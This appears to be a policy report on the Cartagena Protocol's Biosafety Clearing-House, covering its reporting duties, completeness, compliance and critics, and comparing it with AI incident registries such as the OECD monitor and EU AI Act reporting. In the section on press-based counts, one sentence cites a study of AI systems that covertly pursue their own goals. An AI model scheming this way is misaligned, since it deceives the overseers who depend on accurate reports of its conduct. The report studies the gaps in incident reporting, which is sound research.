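# The Cartagena Protocol's Biosafety Clearing-House as a model for international AI information exchange

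## How the Biosafety Clearing-House works

The Biosafety Clearing-House is a public online database where governments share their laws on genetically modified organisms, their decisions about them, and the risk assessments behind those decisions. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an international treaty, established the database and requires member governments to keep supplying it with this information. Several bodies have proposed international registries for artificial intelligence, and these plans can be compared with the clearing-house, which has operated for about two decades.

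### The Protocol and its purpose

The Protocol supplements the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on biodiversity, and only members of the Convention may join the Protocol. Governments adopted it in Montreal on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003. It is named after the Colombian city where negotiators had planned to conclude it, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) training module *An introduction to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2023). States and regional organisations, such as the European Union, that agree to be bound by the Protocol are called Parties.

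The treaty covers living modified organisms (LMOs). The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) defines an LMO as any living organism with a novel combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. "Living" covers anything able to transfer or replicate genetic material, including viruses and sterile organisms. "Modern biotechnology" means working directly on DNA or other nucleic acids, or fusing cells from different taxonomic families, to achieve a result that traditional breeding could not. A modified maize kernel is therefore an LMO, but the oil pressed from it is not.

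The Protocol aims to protect biological diversity from harm by living modified organisms, especially when they cross borders, while taking human health into account. Under its precautionary approach, a country may restrict an import even when the science on possible harm is incomplete. The rules on cross-border movement exclude medicines for humans that other international agreements cover.

The Parties acknowledged in the preamble that many countries, especially developing countries, have limited capacity to deal with the risks of LMOs. This is largely why the Protocol has a clearing-house. The term comes from banking, where banks exchanged cheques and settled the difference at a clearing house. Under Article 20, the Biosafety Clearing-House exists to ease the exchange of scientific, technical, environmental and legal information on LMOs and to help Parties carry out the Protocol.

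The Meeting of the Parties, the Protocol's governing body, decides how the system operates. The Secretariat of the Convention, in Montreal, maintains the central portal. Each Party names one or more competent national authorities, which handle applications and decisions, and a national focal point, who answers for the country's records in the clearing-house. (A separate focal point handles the country's general dealings with the Secretariat.)

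### What governments must report

Article 20 requires each Party to make available:

- its laws, regulations and guidelines for carrying out the Protocol, and the information other Parties need for the import procedure described below;
- any bilateral, regional or multilateral agreements on LMOs;
- summaries of the risk assessments or environmental reviews that its regulatory process generates;
- its final decisions on importing or releasing LMOs;
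- its periodic national reports on how it has carried out the Protocol.

Parties must submit *summaries* of assessments and *final* decisions, so the database holds the results of regulation but not the full file behind each case. Governments also submit national reports in rounds. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Operation and activities of the Biosafety Clearing-House* (2024), a decision from October 2024, the Meeting of the Parties urged governments to start preparing the fifth round.

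Other articles add duties that apply only after a particular event, such as an import request, a domestic approval or the escape of a modified organism. Most of the deadlines apply to these duties.

### Advance informed agreement

Advance informed agreement is the procedure for the first shipment of an LMO intended for release into the importing Party's environment, such as seed for planting. It does not cover LMOs in transit, LMOs for contained use (in a closed laboratory, for instance), or commodities for food, feed or processing.

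1. The exporting Party notifies the importing Party's competent authority in writing, or makes the exporter do so. Annex I of the treaty sets the minimum content, which includes the genetic modification and the technique used, the intended use, the quantity, an existing risk assessment and the LMO's legal status in the exporting country. If the exporting country has banned the LMO at home, the notification must give the reasons.
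2. The importing Party acknowledges receipt within 90 days. It states whether the notification looks complete and whether the case will proceed under domestic law or under the Protocol's own procedure.
3. Within 270 days of receiving the notification, the importing Party sends its decision to the notifier and to the clearing-house. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, prohibit it, request more information, or extend the period by a defined time. It must give reasons for anything short of unconditional approval.

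The 90-day period falls within the 270-day period because both start on the day the notification arrives. The process can still take well over nine months, because days spent waiting for extra information do not count and Article 10 sets no maximum length for an extension.

If the importing Party fails to acknowledge the notification or to decide in time, its silence does not count as consent, and the exporter gains no right to ship. However, Article 10 allows the Party to inform the notifier, within the first 90 days, that the shipment can proceed after at least 90 days without written consent.

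The importing Party must base its decision on a risk assessment, which it may require the exporter to carry out and the notifier to pay for. Under Article 12, a Party that changes its decision because of new scientific information must inform the clearing-house and earlier notifiers within 30 days and give its reasons. An exporter with new evidence can request a review, and the Party must reply with reasons within 90 days.

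UNEP's *Information-sharing Obligations on Becoming a Party to the Cartagena Protocol* (2023) explains that the notification and the acknowledgement are shared only between the exporting and importing sides. An official in a third country can look up the decision, but the Protocol does not require anyone to publish the pending application.

### Commodities for food, feed or processing

Article 11 covers bulk grain and similar goods. When a Party makes a final decision on the domestic use, including sale, of an LMO that might be exported as food or feed or for processing, it must inform all other Parties through the clearing-house within 15 days, even if no one yet plans to ship it. Field trials are exempt. Annex II lists what the report must contain, including the approved uses, the authority responsible, any unique identifier and a risk assessment report.

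UNEP describes advance informed agreement as a bilateral procedure and Article 11 as essentially a multilateral exchange centred on the clearing-house. The Protocol does not require an exporter of commodity grain to notify the importing country. Only the importing country's own law can require notification, which is why Article 11 also obliges Parties to post their import rules. The database is the treaty's main means for a grain-importing country to find out which modified varieties a cargo could contain.

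A developing country, or one with an economy in transition, that has no import law for such goods can declare through the clearing-house that it will decide on first imports after a risk assessment and within 270 days. If it misses that deadline, its silence counts as neither consent nor refusal unless it has specified otherwise.

The intended use determines the procedure, so one organism can fall under both. UNEP gives the example of a modified cassava that a country approves for its own farmers. Exports of the cassava for eating come under Article 11, while exports for planting need advance informed agreement.

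### Accidental releases and illegal shipments

Two further articles come closest to incident reporting. Article 17 applies when a Party knows of a release under its jurisdiction that leads, or may lead, to an LMO unintentionally crossing a border, and that is likely to have significant adverse effects on biological diversity in other states. As soon as it knows, the Party must notify the states that may be affected, the clearing-house and, where appropriate, international organisations. The notification should cover the estimated quantity and traits of the LMO, the date and circumstances of the release, possible harm, possible countermeasures and a contact for further information. The Party must also consult the affected states immediately so that they can respond. To allow this at short notice, every Party must register an emergency contact by the day the Protocol takes effect for it.

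Article 17 does not cover a release that stays within one country, however damaging, or one that crosses a border but is not likely to cause significant harm.

Article 25 deals with shipments that break a Party's domestic rules for implementing the Protocol. The affected Party may ask the country of origin to take back or destroy the LMO at its own expense, and each Party must report any cases concerning it to the clearing-house. The article sets no deadline. The Meeting of the Parties adopted working definitions of illegal and unintentional movements in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Unintentional transboundary movements and emergency measures* (2016), apparently because the distinction was unclear.

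| What has happened | Article | Deadline for informing the clearing-house |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on a first import for release into the environment | 10 | 270 days from receipt of the notification, subject to extension |
| Domestic approval of an LMO that traders may export as a commodity | 11 | 15 days from the decision |
| Change to an earlier import decision | 12 | 30 days |
| Release likely to cause significant harm across a border | 17 | As soon as the Party knows |
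| Illegal shipment | 25 | None |
| New law, risk assessment summary or other final decision | 20 | None |

Fixed deadlines are the exception. UNEP's guide for new users, *An introduction to the Biosafety Clearing House* (2023), marks 12 of the 19 entries in its timetable "no specification".

### Confidential information

Companies that apply to sell an LMO submit data they would rather keep from competitors. Article 21 lets the notifier mark information as confidential, and the importing Party can ask for a justification. If the Party disagrees, it must consult the notifier and offer an internal review before disclosing the information. A notifier who still objects can withdraw the application, and the Party must then keep commercial information confidential, including items still in dispute.

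Every case has a minimum public file because four things can never be confidential while an application stands: the notifier's name and address, a general description of the LMO, a summary of the risk assessment, and methods and plans for emergency response.

The clearing-house has no restricted area for trade secrets. Everything published in it is open to anyone, and UNEP instructs governments not to submit confidential material. Each national authority separates confidential from public information before uploading.

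### From national file to public record

A minister names the country's focal point for the Convention, who endorses the focal point for the Protocol, who in turn endorses the focal point for the clearing-house. The Secretariat enters these names when it receives a signed nomination, and governments enter almost everything else.

The focal point can register national authorised users in other ministries and agencies, who draft records on their own subjects. These drafts stay hidden from the public until the focal point validates them by checking their accuracy and publishing them, at which point they appear immediately. UNEP describes this control as exclusive, so a country's decision reaches the public without approval from a reviewer in Montreal. The arrangement respects sovereignty and limits the Secretariat's workload, but one busy official can delay a whole country's reporting.

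The system keeps two classes of record. National records contain what a government has decided or is obliged to report: laws, competent authorities, decisions, regulatory risk assessments and national reports. *BCH Importance to CPB*, a training presentation, describes them as the property of the government. Reference records contain shared background, such as descriptions of LMOs, genes and parent organisms, detection laboratories and library items. Any registered user can submit a reference record, and the Secretariat validates these records, except simple contact details, before publication. A risk assessment is a national record if a regulator produced it and a reference record if a university or another independent body did.

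For each type of record, users fill in a common format, which is a standard form with required fields. The *Common Format for Registering Information in the BCH* for a country's decision notes that the user may also need the forms for the competent authority, the contact, the risk assessment and the LMO, so a decision is one of a set of linked records. The main text must be in one of the six official UN languages, but attached documents can be in any language, so a reader may find a summary in English and the evidence in another language.

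A unique identifier links records from different countries. The clearing-house uses a system for modified plants from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Each code has nine characters in three parts: two or three for the applicant, five or six for the transformation event (the particular insertion of new DNA), and a final digit that helps catch typing errors. The developer generates the code and puts it in the application. After approval, the national authority can forward it to the OECD, whose product database passes it to the clearing-house automatically. When breeders cross two approved plants, the applicant may join the existing codes or create a new one. Animals had no equivalent system in May 2023, though the OECD was looking into one, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Informal Advisory Committee on the Biosafety Clearing-House*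 (2023).

The Secretariat finished moving the system to a new platform in November 2021. The same committee, which advises on the system's technical development, welcomed the better search function, the country profile pages and the ability to compare decisions and risk assessments for the same LMO. Governments can embed clearing-house records in their own websites or build a national site with Bioland, an optional tool from the Secretariat. The committee also discussed links with EUginius, a European database of modified organisms, and with databases run by the OECD, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the industry association CropLife International. It recommended that the system alert a record's owner when someone edits or deletes another record it links to.

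A country may also keep its required information on a partner institution's system. The partner must name a responsible contact, hold written confirmation of its role from the government, and keep the data openly available 24 hours a day. If the partner withdraws, it must transfer the data to the clearing-house.

### One crop followed through: Nigeria's cowpea

Cowpea, or black-eyed pea, is a staple food in West Africa, and the caterpillar of the pod borer moth destroys much of the crop. Researchers gave the plant a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* so that it makes a protein that kills the caterpillar. The Institute for Agricultural Research in Zaria, Nigeria, then applied to release the modified cowpea commercially.

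Nigeria's regulator granted the permit on 22 January 2019. The published record, the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Decision Document for a permit for the Commercial release* (2019), is dated 4 February, 13 days later. The applicant was Nigerian, so there was no foreign exporter and no notification. The record lists the case as a release into the environment, approved with conditions, and reproduces the conditions at length. The permit holder must report new risks or unintended effects without delay, supply a method for detecting the modified plant, and report where farmers grow it and in what volumes.

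The record gives less detail about the reasons for the decision, with only a line about compliance with Nigeria's biosafety law. The fuller explanation is in the attached permit, the National Biosafety Management Agency's *Decision Document for a permit for the Commercial release* (2019). In it, the agency explained that it had considered the advice of two expert committees and the applicant's risk assessment, and had found harm to the environment or human health unlikely. The attachment also gives the permit's expiry date, 31 December 2022.

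The decision links to the plant's reference record, the Biosafety Clearing-House's *Pod Borer-resistant cowpea*, with the identifier AAT-7Ø9AA-4. This page is for specialists. It lists each inserted gene and its source, places the single insertion on chromosome 2, reports that the insertion stayed stable through at least ten generations, and links to EUginius. It also counts the records that refer to it, including four decisions and five regulatory risk assessments.

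The Nigerian decision has no direct link to its own risk assessment, although the form provides for one. Readers have to use the plant's identifier, which brings up a Biosafety Clearing-House list containing the Nigerian committee's recommendation and a later Ghanaian review. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Conditional commodity clearance of wheat event HB4* (2022), South Africa's record on a drought-tolerant wheat, links directly to the assessment. The shared identifier lets readers find an assessment even when a record filled in less carefully lacks the link. It also works when names are inconsistent, as in the Nigerian and Ghanaian papers, which between them call the cowpea AAT709A, AAT 709A, 709A and AAT-709AA-4.

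From these pages, an official in a neighbouring country can learn which genes to test for, which authority to contact, which concerns led the Nigerian regulator to impose conditions, and that a modified variety of a widely traded food is now in commercial use in Nigeria. The official cannot adopt Nigeria's conclusion unexamined, at least for planting, because Annex III of the Protocol calls for case-by-case assessment in the environment likely to receive the LMO.

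Ghana, which imports cowpea from Nigeria, approved the same plant on 30 June 2022. The National Biosafety Authority's *Decision Document for Environmental Release and Placing on the Market* (2022) draws on field trials in Nigeria (2014 and 2015) and Ghana (2016), and mentions Nigeria's approval in its discussion of trade. The applicant supplied the trial data, so this decision is weak evidence that the clearing-house changed anything.

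A second Ghanaian decision, made the same day, is better evidence. The National Biosafety Authority's *Decision Document for Registration of Genetically Modified Organism* (2022) concerns a herbicide-tolerant soybean for food, feed or processing. It lists the clearing-house as a source, alongside the applicant's file and the OECD and Food and Agriculture Organization databases. Officials compiled a table of approvals in other jurisdictions, from the United States in 1998 to Nigeria in August 2021. They concluded from the assessments in South Africa and 13 other jurisdictions that the soybean raised no biosafety concern, and approved it for three years. Using other countries' assessments in this way saves a small regulator a great deal of work. The authority also inferred a "history of safe use" from more than two decades of approvals and use, but its table contains only dates, uses and the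 names of authorities, and no monitoring results from countries where people had grown or eaten the crop.

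## How complete and useful the clearing-house has been

A database like this falls short if important countries stay outside the treaty, members do not file, records are wrong, or officials never consult them. The evidence on membership and filing is fairly good because the Secretariat can check names against a list. The evidence on accuracy is poor, and the evidence on use is even worse.

### Membership

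The Protocol had 173 Parties in April 2026, the same number the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported in late 2024. Most governments have joined, but several of the largest growers and exporters of modified crops have not, including the United States, Argentina and Canada. Australia, which exports modified canola and cotton, has not joined either. The United States cannot join until it ratifies the Convention on Biological Diversity, which it has never done.

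Non-Parties may file records voluntarily. By May 2012, Argentina, Australia, Canada and the United States had supplied 233 of the 905 decisions in the database on releasing LMOs or using them as commodities, according to a count by the Convention on Biological Diversity. The United States had filed 119, more than any Party. The four countries had supplied far fewer of the assessments behind their decisions. Canada had supplied 61 for its 64 decisions and Argentina 10 for its 21, while the United States and Australia had supplied none. An official in an importing country could learn from the database that American regulators had approved a maize variety, but had to look elsewhere for their reasons.

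### Completeness

The simplest duty is to name the people other governments should contact. A 2012 assessment by the Convention on Biological Diversity found that 99% of Parties had named a focal point for the Protocol and 87% had also named a competent authority. The Convention's *Analysis of information for the assessment and review of the effectiveness* (2020) provides a later comparison. Its *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) lists the Parties whose details were still missing in June 2026. The 2026 percentages below are calculated from those lists and a total of 173 Parties.

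| Contact on file | 2012 | 2020 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal point for the Protocol | 99% | 98% | Uzbekistan missing |
| Focal point for the clearing-house | 99% | 99% | All Parties able to name one |
| Competent national authority | 87% | 89% | 92% (13 missing) |
| Emergency contact under Article 17 | 44% | 78% | 86% (25 missing) |

Parties improved most at registering an emergency contact, who receives warnings that a modified organism may be crossing the border. The 25 Parties without one include Brazil, one of the largest growers of modified soybean.

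Laws take longer to file because a government has to adopt them first. In 2020, 55% of some 93 Parties with comparable answers reported that their legal and administrative measures were fully in place, and 39% reported that they were partly in place. All the Parties in the Western European and Others group had full measures, compared with 8% of those in Latin America and the Caribbean. As of June 2026, the Compliance Committee was still pursuing seven Parties that reported partial measures but had published either none of them or only a framework from an earlier UNEP project. The seven included Paraguay, a large soybean exporter.

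Parties have become more punctual in filing national reports. For the fourth round, 99 Parties had submitted a complete report by 15 January 2020, more than three months after the deadline. For the fifth, 119 Parties (69%) met the deadline of 28 February 2026, and the total had reached 135 (78%) by June. The rate was 95% in the Western European and Others group but 63% in Asia and the Pacific. One possible reason for the improvement is that the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity warned governments, in *Upcoming deadline to submit the fifth national report*, that late reports would not count in the 2026 review of the Protocol. Only 24 had filed when the Secretariat issued this notice.

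A full breakdown of the clearing-house's records, including decisions and risk assessments, dates from May 2012, so it is a better guide to proportions than to current size. The database then held 14,129 records, more than half of them (7,866) entries in a scientific bibliography. Countries had supplied 3,336, including 720 national laws, 972 decisions and other communications, and 651 risk assessments.

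Only 25 Parties had filed any decision under the two main procedures, and Spain, Japan, South Korea and Colombia accounted for over half of the Parties' total. The others were not necessarily neglecting their duties, because many countries have few decisions to make. In the 2020 analysis, only 15 Parties reported deciding on an import for release into the environment during the reporting period. A reader cannot tell from an empty country page alone whether officials failed to file or had nothing to file.

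In 2012, Parties had filed 88% as many risk assessments as decisions, up from 54% in March 2010. However, the Secretariat calculated this by dividing all assessments by all decisions, so a surplus in one country can hide a gap in another. Costa Rica had filed 34 assessments for 12 decisions, while Mexico had filed 5 for 47 and China none for 22. The Secretariat also found that 83% of decisions had an assessment attached.

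The Secretariat also compared the database with Biotradestatus, an industry list of modified crops on the market, and found that the clearing-house held 93 decisions for every 100 entries on the list. The Secretariat called the comparison unrefined, and it is weak evidence of coverage. A dozen countries can each make a decision on the same crop, so the two totals could match even if many crops were missing from the clearing-house.

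The largest known gap is in records of accidents and illegal shipments. In June 2026 the Compliance Committee noted that governments had described such cases in their fifth national reports but, in "numerous instances", had not shared them through the clearing-house. Parties publish their national reports in the same database, so a reader may find some of these cases in the questionnaire answers, but a search for incident records will miss them. The Committee did not say how many cases were missing, so any count based on incident records would be too low by an unknown amount.

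In October 2024, the Meeting of the Parties adopted a decision on the clearing-house that urged Parties to make all required information "systematically available", according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The decision named legal measures, decisions on import or release, and unintentional or illegal movements.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* sets out the 2026 review's own measure of completeness. The measure uses governments' answers to 12 questions in their national reports about whether they have made each type of required information available. A government that wrongly believes it has made everything available will therefore count as complete unless someone compares its answers with the database.

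### Accuracy

At its December 2025 meeting in Montreal, the clearing-house's advisory committee asked for the system to detect broken web links automatically, identify missing required information and alert officials when a record was due for review, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. It also asked the Secretariat to keep checking reference records for consistency and to delete duplicates. The committee gave no error rate, so its requests show that these faults exist but not how common they are.

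Some of these problems arise because records go out of date. A ministry redesigns its website and the link to a biosafety law stops working, or a parliament amends the law and nobody replaces the old text. The forms include a section on when the owner should confirm or update the record. Committee members discussed simplifying this section by setting a standard interval for reconfirmation, since readers cannot otherwise tell whether an old record is still correct or has been abandoned. The Secretariat can send a reminder, but the government that owns the record has to correct it.

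Older records also have gaps because the forms used to require less information. In 2012 the Secretariat planned to let governments amend and republish these records without filling in every field that had since become compulsory. This made partial corrections easier but left some records incomplete.

In October 2024 the Meeting of the Parties asked governments to check that their records were current, that they had uploaded the right documents and that their links worked. A separate decision from the same meeting urged them to keep the database consistent with their national reports, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The advisory committee's list 14 months later suggests that these requests had not solved the problem.

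The clearing-house, the OECD and the Food and Agriculture Organization categorize modified traits differently, so a search for one kind of trait can return different organisms in each database. The Secretariat is working with the other two organizations to align the categories. The advisory committee warned against applying artificial intelligence and large language models to scientific information, but asked the Secretariat to investigate automated translation.

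### Use

The detailed visitor figures date from 2011, when the site received 146,493 visits, or about 400 a day, from 87,456 unique visitors. Visits had risen 16% in a year and unique visitors 4%. The Secretariat reported that 55% of visits came from developing countries, up from 40%, but it counted every country outside Japan and the Western European and Others group as developing, including South Korea and Russia.

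These figures leave out some readers. At the time, the Secretariat sent quarterly copies of the database on DVD to officials in 31 countries with poor internet connections. The clearing-house also hosted online discussions and live conferences, which drew 1,243 participants between the 2010 and 2012 Meetings of the Parties, though more than half of them belonged to a single group for people who manage or submit records.

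In May 2023, a senior Secretariat official told the advisory committee that statistics since the move to the new platform indicated success (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2023). The 2026 review compares active users and visits in the year to February 2026 with the year to June 2024.

Even good traffic data would not show whether the clearing-house changed a regulator's decision. Showing that requires records such as those of Ghana's soybean approval, in which officials listed the clearing-house among their sources. Replies from Parties and others, summarized by the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025), included calls for standard data-sharing systems and prompt filing. Late filing matters most to a small regulator that wants to consult another country's assessment while still reviewing an application.

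### Training and money

UNEP has run three training projects for the clearing-house, funded by the Global Environment Facility, which finances the treaty's work in developing countries. The second project trained 32 regional advisers, who then taught officials in their regions, and focal points from 45 countries attended its first three workshops. By mid-2012 the project had reached only 50 of the 147 eligible Parties, although the Meeting of the Parties had asked that all of them receive support.

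The third project had closed by December 2025. The Meeting of the Parties praised its "successful implementation" in 2024 and urged donors to continue it. The advisory committee also commended it and asked the Secretariat to preserve the network of advisers. Both assessments came from bodies whose members the project served. Neither includes a comparison of filing before and after training, which would be a more useful test.

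Training also does little for an office with too few staff. In the 2020 analysis, 94% of Parties reported permanent biosafety staff, but only 47% considered the number adequate.

In December 2025, less than three months before the fifth national reports were due, several members of the advisory committee pointed out that many eligible Parties had not yet received their GEF funds for the reports. The Compliance Committee later asked for earlier support in future rounds. It also noted that governments with few staff had struggled to prepare reports under the Convention and its Protocols for the same date. Funding may now become steadier, because the GEF's latest budget includes a reserve that can pay for global or regional biosafety projects.

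### What happens to a Party that does not file

The Compliance Committee is a small elected body that examines whether Parties meet their obligations, and the clearing-house is one of its main sources of evidence. At its eighth meeting, the Committee agreed a routine in which the Secretariat checks each national report for consistency and completeness, reviews the Party's records in the clearing-house and identifies what is missing (Convention on Biological Diversity, 2012). In 2024 the Committee reviewed how far the fourth national reports agreed with the clearing-house, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. Comparing the two can reveal that a government has reported having a biosafety law but has never published it in the clearing-house.

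Three months after a reporting deadline, the Secretariat contacts the Parties that have not filed. In the current round, the Committee asked its chair to write to any Party with a report still missing on 30 November 2026. By June, Afghanistan, North Korea, Dominica, Fiji and Niue had submitted neither a fourth nor a fifth report. The Committee will treat these five as individual cases of non-compliance at its next meeting.

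A persistent case can go to the Meeting of the Parties, which in 2024 formally cautioned Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea for missing reports. Belize and Libya then accepted GEF money and filed their fourth and fifth reports. Papua New Guinea did not file, and by June 2026 it had missed three reports in a row. The Committee recommended that the Parties express "grave concern" and ask the Committee to propose measures for their thirteenth meeting. The Convention's next conference is in 2028, so if the two bodies meet together again, Papua New Guinea has about two more years before it could face stronger measures.

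The Committee similarly asks Parties without biosafety laws for an action plan with dates. In June 2026 it was following 18 such plans and waiting for plans from eight more governments. Six of the eight had ignored repeated requests, and the Committee concluded that it had "exhausted its means of written communication". It decided to invite them to online meetings instead.

The Committee believes that its work has made the database more complete and accurate. This is its own assessment, but the two reports from Belize, the two from Libya and the growing number of emergency contacts support it. Money and persistent reminders appear to work when the missing item is a form that an official can complete, but less well when a parliament has to act. The Committee acknowledged only limited progress on legislation.

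The clearing-house now highlights Parties that actively publish records, which the Committee thought might encourage others to do the same.

### The Yerevan meeting

The twelfth Meeting of the Parties took place in Yerevan, Armenia, during the UN Biodiversity Conference of 19 to 31 October 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that a subsidiary body had prepared a recommendation in August on the review of the Protocol. The Compliance Committee wanted the meeting to remind Parties to publish their laws and urge them to file missing information on illegal and unintentional movements. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Overview of activities for Parties and observers in the 2025-2026 biennium* (2026) also lists the advisory committee's recommendations and a new template for national biosafety websites on the agenda.

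Governments adopted eight decisions under the Protocol on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026), which relied on a count by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. That day's decisions covered compliance and reporting, among other subjects. The official summary, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), mentions decisions on risk assessment of LMOs and on synthetic biology but not the clearing-house. Neither account shows whether the Parties accepted the Committee's wording on missing records or on Papua New Guinea.

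### Objections to the treaty and to the database

Critics of the Protocol argue that it obstructs useful biotechnology. Its rules apply to plants made with a particular technique, even if they are no riskier than conventionally bred ones, and its precautionary approach makes refusal easy. Companies can spread the cost of applications over large sales, but a public institute working on a staple crop for poor farmers often cannot, so critics expect the rules to block some of the most valuable crops.

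Defenders reply that the Protocol leaves the decision to each country and requires it to assess the risks case by case. A plant that is harmless in one place may cross with wild relatives in another, so approval abroad is an incomplete guide. Defenders see weak regulators as a reason to build capacity. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) treats that capacity as a precondition for sound decisions on synthetic biology, especially in developing countries. Some defenders think the treaty is too weak. Lim (2025) complained in *Discussions on risk assessment of living modified organisms stuck in a loop* that a small minority of Parties had blocked further guidance on risk assessment at a meeting in Panama.

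Both sides have interests at stake. Seed companies profit from faster approvals, and their association, CropLife International, has a seat on the clearing-house's advisory committee. Third World Network, which published Lim's article, campaigns for stricter biosafety rules.

In the 2020 analysis, among the Parties that gave the outcome of an import decision for release into the environment, seven reported approval with conditions, two reported approval without conditions and two reported a prohibition. Prohibitions were therefore uncommon, but the sample was very small. The critics' more serious claim is about crops that developers abandon before applying, which do not appear in any register of decisions.

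Most of this dispute is about import rules, and someone who wants to relax them can still want a public record of who approved what. The biotechnology industry kept such a list itself, called Biotradestatus, and the four exporting countries outside the treaty filed their decisions voluntarily. The objections to the database are more practical. Governments file late or leave out incidents, and the paperwork falls on offices that are often short of staff.

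## Existing and proposed registries for AI incidents and decisions

An incident registry records events in which a technology caused harm or nearly did. A decision registry records what authorities have approved, restricted or refused, and the assessments behind those decisions. The Biosafety Clearing-House is mainly a decision registry, and its coverage of incidents is its weakest part. At the end of 2026, several public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from the news, but no international database collects governments' decisions on AI systems. This is partly because most governments do not approve AI products before sale, so they have few formal decisions to share.

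*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) identifies seven features on which reporting systems differ, including who submits and receives reports, whether the law requires them, and what happens afterwards. The table compares the main existing schemes on similar points. "Provider" is the EU AI Act's term for a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name.

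| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Who can see the entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incidents monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | OECD | None | Anyone |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone, where an authority adopts the form | The authority that adopts it | None | Depends on the authority |
| EU incident reports, high-risk systems | Providers | National regulator, which tells the European Commission | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | Regulators |
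| EU incident reports, most capable general-purpose models | Providers | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Regulators |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Providers, and public bodies that use the systems | Database run by the Commission | Before sale or use | Anyone, apart from restricted entries |

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor entered its first phase in 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*. It counts an event as an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm counts as a hazard.

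The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how software finds and sorts these events:

1. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
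3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles describe only possible harm, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes the title, summary and details such as country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

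The software adds articles to an event for only four days. Later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event, so a long court case or investigation can inflate the count.

In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 incidents and hazards. The total is hard to interpret because the entries vary so much. One entry from that week is about a South Korean student who used AI to cheat in exams, and another is about AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year. The monitor counts public warnings about AI by the head of MI6 and the investor Jaan Tallinn as separate hazards, and it lists a single fall in the price of Bitcoin twice. It also lists an attempted scam in Taiwan as an incident, although bank staff stopped it before the victim lost any money and the OECD's definition requires actual harm.

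The OECD does not verify the news reports, and it warns readers not to present the entries as the official views of the OECD or its members. A government reading the monitor therefore gets a lead to follow up rather than another government's account of what happened.

### What press-based counts miss

The OECD accepts that its entries are probably only a subset of all incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses a six-stage funnel to explain why incidents go missing. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, and make a record that survives. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the case must fit the database's definition.

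The losses compound from stage to stage. Suppose, with invented figures, that one kind of harm has a 90% chance of passing each of six stages and another has a 70% chance. About 53% of the first kind would reach the database, and about 12% of the second. This modest difference in visibility would make the first kind look more than four times as common as the second, even if both happened equally often.

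AI incident registries are most likely to record sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking victims. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 cases involving children, drew on the OECD monitor and two other collections, all of which rely mainly on English-language sources. It warns that slow harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals. Such cases are often technical and kill nobody, so journalists have little reason to cover them.

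Well-known companies also attract more coverage. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to US investors. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. Those figures do not separate the effect of unsafe products from that of OpenAI's size and fame.

Trends in AI incidents are also hard to interpret. Booth (2026) writes in TIME that reports in the AI Incident Database, a separate, human-reviewed collection, rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if coverage of AI has grown faster than coverage of its failures. Neither figure measures the failure rate per use of AI systems.

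The monitor is better suited to tracking public attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted its reports into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and traced which gained or lost coverage relative to the others. News stories are much less useful for finding causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and the businesses that deploy their systems can collect detailed data on a failure, but outsiders cannot analyse data that these companies keep private.

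### A common form for incident reports

Direct reporting could fill some of these gaps, and the OECD has designed a form for it. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible fields from four existing systems and kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three of the systems, and the remaining 19 added other details.

Seven fields are compulsory: the title, the description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation behind it are all optional. Keeping these fields optional makes sense for members of the public who may not know the answers, and authorities can make more fields compulsory on their own forms. But two countries with reports about the same product may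 be unable to match them unless both require its name.

The framework is a data format that countries may adopt, so it creates no duty to report. Perset and colleagues expected to test it by letting people submit incidents directly to the monitor. In early December 2026, 21 months after the framework's publication, the OECD still described the submission process as under development.

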